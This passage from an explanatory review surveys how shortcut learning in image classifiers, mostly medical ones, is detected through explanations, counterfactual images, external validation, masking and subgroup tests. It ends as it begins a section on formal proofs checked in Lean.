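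In another experiment, they used people who lacked even that familiarity. A classifier sorted posts from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the test posts correctly, partly by relying on words such as "Posting" that have nothing to do with religion. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion compared explanations of the two classifiers, and most of them picked the one that did better on the web pages. Other workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to them, which made each classifier considerably more accurate on the web pages. This took three people less than 11 minutes in total per classifier. According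 to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers that relied on such irrelevant words.

Saliency maps highlight parts of an image, so they can't show that a model relies on a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, which no single patch can explain.

### Changing the picture until the answer changes

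A counterfactual image is a picture that a program has altered, ideally as little as possible, until the model gives a different answer. It can reveal whether the model relies on an object, a tone or a texture. If a model for recognising smiles changes its answer when the mouth changes, it is probably working as intended. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the model may have learned a shortcut if a change unrelated to smiling can also change its answer. The paper adds that good counterfactual images are hard to make because the requirements can conflict. People must be able to notice the change, each image should ideally alter a single concept, and a set of images should reveal everything the model uses.

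Some programs change a feature that the user has chosen, so they can only test for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests whether a model that looks for fluid around the lungs relies on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The program redraws each image as if it had been taken from the other direction. Like the spurious score, this test works even if the test data contain the same bias as the training data. The redrawn images can also help to repair the model. Adding them to the training data lowered the measure of reliance from 0.593 to 0.115 under the strongest bias.

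The alternative is to specify only the answer the model should give and let the program find the changes that produce it. This can expose features nobody suspected, provided someone can recognise them.

### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, took this second approach with five classifiers that judge from a photograph whether a mark on the skin is likely to be cancerous. The team tested them on melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, and on harmless marks that resemble it. Two of the classifiers came from phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a famous academic classifier, and ModelDerm was an early version of one later approved for use in Europe. The fifth was a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition.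 None of the five performed satisfactorily on the only test set that was certain not to overlap with their training data.

The engineers extracted the two app models from their Android installation files and converted the classifiers to run in the same software. For each classifier they then trained generators, which are networks that redraw images. A generator G receives a photograph x and a target score c, and its output has to meet three conditions:

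- The new image looks real to a second network, which is learning to tell generated images from real ones.
- The classifier f gives the new image roughly the target score: f(G(x, c)) ≈ c.
- The change is reversible, so that redrawing the new image with the original score as the target roughly restores the photograph: G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x.

The third condition keeps the new image close to the original. DeGrave and colleagues also corrected a flaw that let an earlier version of the method alter features with no effect on the classifier. They trained ten generators, because each classifier needed one for ordinary photographs and another for close-ups taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each took a week to a month to train.

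For each of five classifiers, a generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The team compared these versions with each other rather than with the original, so that changes the generator made to every picture would not mislead them. Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, rejected images with visible flaws. The team kept 192 photographs, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

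The dermatologists annotated the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had labeled malignant. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences they saw, at first in their own words. After each dermatologist had annotated 100 pairs, the team grouped these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so annotating all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

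For every classifier, the most common difference was how dark the mark was. Darker marks usually made a classifier more likely to answer "malignant", and dermatologists interpret them the same way. Some classifiers also responded to irregular networks of pigment, the number of colours or a blue-white veil, all of which dermatologists look for. When Scanoma wrongly called one harmless mark malignant, partly because of its pigment network, the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy of it.

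Other features were harder to justify. Hair on the surrounding skin usually counted towards "benign" in the close-ups, and skin texture influenced Scanoma and ModelDerm. All five classifiers were more likely to predict "malignant" when the surrounding skin was darker. They might have been responding to skin tone itself or to lighting and camera settings, and the generated images could not show which. Either would be worrying for patients with dark skin.

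Asking experts did not always produce a clear answer about whether a feature was a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin do not appear in established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can be a sign of age or of past sun exposure, which is a risk factor. Hair and skin texture may show which part of the body is in the picture. DeGrave and colleagues described the relevance of such features as debatable.

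Engineers without medical training could have made the same pairs of images and seen that one was darker, pinker or hairier than the other. They would have struggled to recognise an irregular pigment network or to know which differences matter in diagnosis. The dermatologists probably could not have extracted a model from a phone app or trained a generator to show which image features it relied on.

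The finding about colour depended on both the dermatologists and the engineers. The dermatologists noted a pinker background in up to 42% of the pairs, depending on the classifier. Redness around a mark can be medically significant, but this tint often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested that it came from the lighting or the camera's colour balance. The engineers then shifted the colours of 20,260 real images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm more likely to answer "benign" and Scanoma more likely to answer "malignant", as the annotations had suggested. The engineers could not confirm most of the other features this way, because no available technique could reliably change a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

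A saliency map would probably have missed most of these features. In *More than skin deep*, an article from the engineers' own computer science school, the Allen School, senior team member Su-In Lee explains that skin features can overlap in the same place and differ only in texture or tone.

The audit has no list of the features the classifiers actually used, so it cannot show how many the dermatologists missed. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases may have obscured patterns peculiar to AI, and that a subtle change might affect a classifier strongly without a doctor noticing it. Agreement with experts also does not guarantee accuracy, since Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions.

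This division of work has become a design goal. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) presents a method for finding and repairing shortcuts. The user needs domain knowledge but no data science skills, and nobody has to name the suspected feature beforehand.

### When nobody says what to look for

Neither the students nor the dermatologists had received a list of suspected shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested that situation more strictly, using models in which they had planted the faults. About half of their 200 participants had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning.

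Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw a saliency map, the training images that had most influenced an answer, or a concept score, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that a person defined in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
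|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations of any kind lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, among participants who had no warning. But a 3 is well short of refusing to use the model, and the sound model also got a 3 with training images. Only participants who had both a warning and a concept score rejected the faulty model, and a spurious signal can have a concept score only if someone has already thought of that signal.

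A warning may have helped so little with saliency maps because the maps can be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of hand X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the hospital tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps from models that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. Maps from models that did not rely on the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer who sees a bright tag still has to check that the model depends on it. The blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight, was hard to detect with any of the saliency methods.

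Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations often contain the necessary information even when people cannot see it. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the rest. On images of simple shapes, saliency maps scored 0.80 for a small square, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise spread over the whole image. Explanations that showed influential training images scored higher, at 0.89, 0.88 and 0.80 respectively.

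This shows that an explanation may contain useful information even when people do poorly with it. The result helps less with unknown shortcuts, because the classifier had learned from explanations of 70 models with the same fault it was looking for, and an engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues therefore call for new techniques to use the hidden information.

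It is also unclear how much explanations contribute when people do find a bias. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people which attributes of artificial images mattered to a model. People who only compared images with the model's predictions did about as well overall as those given counterfactual images, and better than those given concept-based explanations, although counterfactual images made certain attributes easier to identify. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from looking at well-chosen examples with the right question in mind, as the 12 students who noticed the snow without a map had done.

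### Clinicians with a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would also protect patients once a model is in use. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read real cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

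Each clinician saw two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of those six cases, and in the other three from a model that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw saliency maps. With the biased model, the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

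Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 with them. That 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit from the maps, but not with one large enough to offset the biased model's harm.

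Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had tried to make the fault obvious by having the model focus entirely on areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected the clinicians to notice. The harm came mainly from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have (a loss of specificity).

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites the 9.1-point drop among its evidence that transparency can be counterproductive. Accuracy fell further without the maps, so the trial doesn't support that reading, though it does support the paper's more general point that explanations are no substitute for verifying a model.

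Other studies find that clinicians follow AI advice whether or not it comes with an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The advice changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations affected what they prescribed. Whatever their attitudes to AI, the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* mostly gave more doses to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug, and judged the drug more effective in those patients.

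The wording of AI advice can matter more than the expertise of the person who receives it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups' decisions stayed unbiased when the system only flagged a risk.

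### Auditing a model and treating a patient

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the difference between auditing a model and using it. An auditor tries to find out what the model relies on and can spend half an hour on 20 pairs of images, whereas a clinician is trying to diagnose a patient, usually from a single X-ray, and has little reason to treat an odd saliency map as evidence about the model. The table orders the studies by how directly participants were asked about the model.

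| Study | Who took part | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | Two dermatologists | How do these two images differ? | They found both medical features and signs of lighting |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 27 students | How does the classifier tell the animals apart? | 25 named the snow or background, up from 12 |
| Sixt and colleagues | 240 users | Which attributes matter to the model? | Counterfactual images did about as well as plain comparison |
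| Adebayo and colleagues | 200 people, half with experience of training models | Would you recommend this model? | Without a warning, they had doubts but did not reject it |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | What is wrong with this patient? | No significant benefit from explanations |

Time pressure is probably only a small part of the difference. Clinicians in the Jabbour trial followed the biased model even though they were taking an online survey rather than working on a busy ward. In a real emergency department, they would have less time to study a map but could examine the patient.

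The distinction does not fully reconcile the results, because Adebayo and colleagues asked their participants to act as auditors and most still failed. The question may have been too general. People can rate a model out of five without working out what it relies on, whereas the students and the dermatologists had to name something specific. The choice of examples also differed. The husky study included two mistakes that directly suggested the model was relying on snow, and DeGrave and colleagues built every pair around a change that affected the classifier's output. Nobody has varied the question, the examples and the time separately in one experiment, so it is not clear which matters most.

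### Lay people and doctors

The Jabbour trial included only clinicians, so it cannot show whether their training protected them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both clinicians and lay people in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from a model that classified ten of them correctly. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a saliency map, similar cases, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a now outdated language model.

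The model's help raised the lay participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations had the largest effect, whether the model was right or wrong. When it was right, they raised accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the bare answer. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. The explanations tended to cite real criteria, such as an asymmetrical shape, that the mark met only partly or unclearly, and they rarely included invented symptoms. A lay person has little basis for disagreeing with such explanations.

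The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with AI, and wrong advice barely affected it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise made them resilient. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy by much. The comparison with the lay participants is also indirect because the tasks differed, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

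When 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians, a larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. This suggests that experience helps, but the measure does not separate deference to the AI from lack of knowledge. A physician who ignored the AI and had the group's average unaided accuracy would have about a 78% chance of getting two cases wrong that the AI also got wrong, and would then count as deferential.

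When physicians saw the AI's answer with a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the deferential share was 19 points higher than when they made their own diagnosis first. This comparison splits 153 physicians into eight groups, so the sample is small.

Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices accepted more of the AI's suggestions, including wrong ones, and experts sometimes rejected correct ones. Written reasoning made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions in both cases. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which ignoring correct advice was the more common and more serious failure.

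Experts may also have less to gain from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study it considers relatively reliable, in which AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The same review describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactual images than with two kinds of saliency map. Greater trust helps only if the model is trustworthy, and the students in the husky study benefited from losing trust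 in the model they were shown.

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly. The saliency maps in the Jabbour trial seem to fail this test. A clinician who noticed that the model was highlighting bones had a reason to distrust its answer, but still had to read the X-ray to find out whether the patient had pneumonia.

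## Tests that expose a shortcut without expert knowledge

An explanation is useful only to someone who can recognise what it highlights. An engineer without that expertise can instead run tests that produce a score. These reveal a shortcut when the score falls but should hold steady, or holds steady but should fall. The table describes four such tests. Most of the evidence on how well they work comes from medical imaging.

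| Test | Input | Procedure | Sign of a shortcut | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Labelled data from a place or time that supplied no training data | Run the finished model on it | The score falls | Shortcuts that also work in the new place |
| Masking | An outline of the region that should matter | Hide the region and test again | The score stays well above chance | Shortcuts inside the region |
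| Negative control | An outcome that the data should not reveal | Train a model to predict it | The model succeeds | The model under investigation may not use the leak |
| Subgroup search | Recorded facts about each case, or the model's internal representation | Compare scores between groups | One group does much worse | Groups that nobody recorded or that the data lack |

### A second hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from one or two of these systems, then tested them on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from elsewhere. They scored the models with the same ranking measure used for the chest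 drain models, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it.

| Trained on | Score on new patients from the same source | Score elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

The two smaller falls in Indiana could be due to chance, since the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 was too large to be due to chance. It is probably related to how common pneumonia was at each hospital, since it appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart can exploit this difference without looking for pneumonia.

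Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 100 people, and 40 people at the first hospital and 10 at the second have pneumonia. A model gives everyone at the first hospital the same high score and everyone at the second the same low one. There are 50 × 150 = 7,500 ways to pair a sick person with a healthy one. The model ranks 3,600 of these pairs correctly (40 × 90) and 600 wrongly (10 × 60). The other 3,300 are ties, which each count as half a correct pair, so the model scores 0.70 overall. Zech and colleagues ranked real patients by hospital alone and got a score of 0.861.

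A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

None of this proves that the pneumonia models used the hospital, so Zech and colleagues directly varied the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the systems. Strengthening the link raised the model's score on the usual test, which used patients from the same two systems, and lowered its score on patients from Indiana. When both halves had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on the usual test and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount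 Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

Testing a model on X-rays from a second hospital takes no medical knowledge, but choosing a hospital that would expose the shortcut does. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A model that relied on the scanner would pass the test if the second hospital had the same arrangement. Zech and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts, such as chest drains or portable scanners for very sick patients, reflect common medical practice and may work almost everywhere.

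### COVID-19 models that failed elsewhere

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained models on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Anything that differed between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with images from the NIH. Their second came from hospitals in one region of Spain.

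Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from more similar sources.

Accuracy can fall for reasons other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. They tried simpler networks in case the original was too complex, but accuracy fell just as far. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since images chosen for publication tend to show visible damage, while a patient can test positive with clear lungs. They therefore counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in accuracy remained, which left shortcuts as the best explanation, though this check relied on radiologists' judgements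 that were already in the data.

To find out which shortcuts the models used, the researchers began with saliency maps, which often highlighted the letters that mark left and right. They then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million. Because pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a model, they also tested 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the odds more than the marker did.

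Shortcuts may also explain some of the score that remained when the models were tested at new hospitals. The models relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model that recognised men would beat chance in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. They measured the loss of half the score, but the rest of their conclusion is an inference, because they did not measure how much of the remaining score came from shortcuts.

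The people who did this audit also seem to have had subject knowledge. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek were medical students working towards doctorates in computer science. They advise other researchers to ask clinicians which irrelevant features a model might exploit.

### X-rays without lungs

An engineer can test for a shortcut by masking the relevant part of an image, without data from a second hospital. If a model can still diagnose a lung disease after the engineer removes the lungs from the image, it must be using something else. The engineer can detect this without guessing what the model is using.

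Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that had supplied DeGrave's negative cases. They trained separate models on complete images, images without lungs and images with only the lungs, using lung outlines that a program had already drawn for another project. Cutting along the outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible, so they also made versions by removing a whole rectangle.

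Even without the rectangle, models scored at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining pixels contained more information than those three facts. For all five conditions in the study, models trained on complete images did better when tested on images without the lungs than on images of only the lungs.

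An engineer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from this seemingly damning result, because images without lungs can still show signs of disease. One of the five conditions was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and fluid can collect close to the edge of the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the images. Of 35 cases in images without lungs, the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart, so there was apparently little left that a doctor would recognise. However, the resident also found complete images hard to judge without knowing more about the patient, which makes the comparison less stark than it appears from the two numbers.

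Tests on photographs of the eye initially gave the opposite result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. A model trained and tested on complete images scored 0.68, compared with 0.78 for one given only the disc and 0.58 for one given everything except the disc. When the team removed a rectangle around the disc, the score was 0.44, no better than guessing, and an engineer might have stopped testing and concluded that the model was sound.

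Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one group of images, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma. The model that saw only discs could reach a perfect score of 1.0 with even the smallest enlargement, so it was responding to size. Doctors look at the proportions within the disc, and its overall size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking did not reveal this shortcut because it lay inside the region that was supposed to matter, and only someone who knew how doctors diagnose glaucoma would have thought to test for it.

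The chest models also show that a drop in performance on new data does not prove that a model relied on a particular shortcut. On NIH images, models trained on complete X-rays scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.62 for pneumonia. Models trained on the lungs alone scored 0.53 and 0.55, although they had never seen the edges of an image, where many shortcuts lie. Differences in patients, labels or equipment may have lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

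### Medical questions without the picture

Many recent models accept both text and images, which allows a cruder form of masking. The engineer removes the whole image and asks the question anyway, so nobody has to decide which region matters.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six widely used sets of questions about images and videos, without showing them the images or videos. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray collection, without the X-rays. On questions it had not been trained on, it beat the leading models and, by more than 10% on average, radiologists who could see the images.

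The share of its accuracy that a model keeps without the images overstates the problem, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions, and a model that answered 75% of them correctly with the images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. Luck does not explain the whole result, though. On a set of 1,042 five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without the images, while random guessing would get 20% right on average.

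The wording of the test matters too. Developers often check their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three sets they tried than when they didn't mention the missing image, so the usual check probably misses many faulty questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the models under comparison can answer correctly without seeing the image. This removed 77% of the microscopy questions. The filter can discard many sound questions, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one model would be right on 49% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the remaining questions only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

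Answering correctly without the image is a fault only if the question was supposed to test image reading. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, found that removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from one medical journal, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on cases from another. The second set may describe its patients well enough for a doctor to reach the diagnosis from the text.

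Clinicians helped to settle this by agreeing on 175 questions from the first journal that nobody should be able to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% for guessing. Gu and colleagues then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. That should make a question easier for anyone who understands it, yet GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. The original wrong options had apparently been helping it find the right answer, perhaps because it had seen similar questions in training.

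GPT-5's accuracy on the 175 questions rose to 66.3% when it had the images, so these results don't show that the models ignore images they are given.

### Beer, beans and knees

Removing the image resembles a negative control, a test that a model should fail unless it uses a shortcut. In a stranger example from a 2024 study, Hill and colleagues trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. ZME Science reports that the models scored 73% for beer and 63% for beans, both better than chance.

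The models had probably exploited differences between X-ray machines and clinics. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes attempts to remove such clues. These attempts had little success, because a model that could no longer use one clue would use another. The models could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

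This test is attractive to an engineer because anyone can see that eating beans leaves no mark on a knee. But somebody has to make sure that the patient's anatomy gives no legitimate clue to the answer. Bones differ between men and women, so if men in the study drank more beer, a model could predict beer drinking better than chance by recognising a patient's sex from real anatomy. A doctor or an epidemiologist would be more likely to think of such clues and to choose an outcome that avoids them.

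A successful prediction also shows only that the data contain usable clues. Another model trained on the same X-rays, such as one for detecting arthritis, might not need those clues.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone uses it. Its "shortcut detectives" are networks that each detect one known kind of clue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate COVID-19 patients from others, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, contained both shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. With only four collections, it is hard to tell whether medical knowledge made the difference or whether the images came from more uniform sources. The test also covers only clues that someone has built a detective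 for.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The same concern has grown with foundation models, large networks that learn general patterns from many images and that other developers adapt to particular tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to several of the tasks it is adapted for. Pathology is especially vulnerable because laboratories stain and scan tissue slices differently, which makes each laboratory's images recognisable.

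de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models with 2,000 small images of five kinds of cancer. Using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the medical centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83.0% of the time.

A model can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information, so de Jong and colleagues also studied the mistakes of a classifier that copies the diagnosis of the most similar images. If hospitals had no influence, about 20% of the images that caused these mistakes should have come from the same hospital as the patient. For the closest such images in Phikon-v2, the share was over 95%.

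Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, turned the contest between hospital and disease into a score for every image. In simplified notation, it is

M = (h − b) / (h + b)

Here b is the average distance from the image to the five most similar images with the same biology from other hospitals, and h is the average distance to the five most similar images with different biology from the same hospital. Distance measures how differently the model represents two images. If b is 0.30 for a tumour image compared with tumours from other hospitals, and h is 0.20 compared with healthy tissue from its own hospital, M is −0.2, which means the model's representation of the image reflects the hospital more than the biology.

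On a collection of lymph node images, the typical score ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 pathology models. The share of images in which a model failed to put biology first ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for the worst model. When Grisi and colleagues deliberately tied hospital to diagnosis in the training data, classifiers built on models with lower scores generally lost more performance.

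Engineers can reduce a signature once they know about it. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models further training and raised their average score on a related robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 is best. One of the models, Phikon-v2, had clustered images by medical centre. After the training it clustered them by whether they showed cancer, even though the centres had played no part in the extra training. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to correct the images' colours and the models' representations had not eliminated the drop in performance between hospitals. Making models larger does not reliably help. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that medium-sized models were at least as robust as larger ones.

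All of this work starts from knowing that the hospital matters. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot identify a misleading factor that nobody has specified. Some differences between hospitals are also medically relevant. A specialist centre may receive patients with rarer or more advanced cancers, so removing every trace of the hospital might also remove some information about the disease.

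### Groups of patients on which a model fails

Sometimes an engineer can expose a shortcut by dividing the existing test set differently. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospital systems scored 0.931 on patients from both together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. That drop would have been enough to raise suspicion without any X-rays from Indiana, and finding it required only a record of where each image came from.

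Hospitals usually have such records, along with the patient's age and sex and the type of scanner. When the relevant fact is missing, as it often is for chest drains, the engineer can use automatic grouping instead, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, but somebody still has to interpret the groups. Grisi and colleagues suggest that such a search could start with the images that have the lowest margins, though they have not yet tried this on an individual model.

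An engineer who checks many groups of patients will also find some where the model seems to do worse only by chance. Among 100 groups, a test with the usual 5% threshold should raise about five false alarms even if the model works equally well for everyone. Fresh data can rule these out, but small groups may have too few patients to show whether the difference is real, and a shortcut may do the most harm in such a group, such as patients with a rare form of a disease.

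The search also requires some cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The drain detector could fail visibly because some patients with a collapsed lung had no drain. In the first COVID-19 dataset, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. A model that had learned to recognise the source would have been right about every patient, leaving no group of failures to find.

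## Solutions that pass the check but miss the intent, in mathematics and code

If the test data contain the same shortcut as the training data, no score on them will reveal it. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof step by step, and a valid proof holds for every case the theorem covers. But the computer cannot check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved.

### What a proof checker guarantees

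Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out an argument down to the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. The most popular tool for such proofs among mathematicians is Lean, a language in which a person or an AI model states a theorem and then proves it. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

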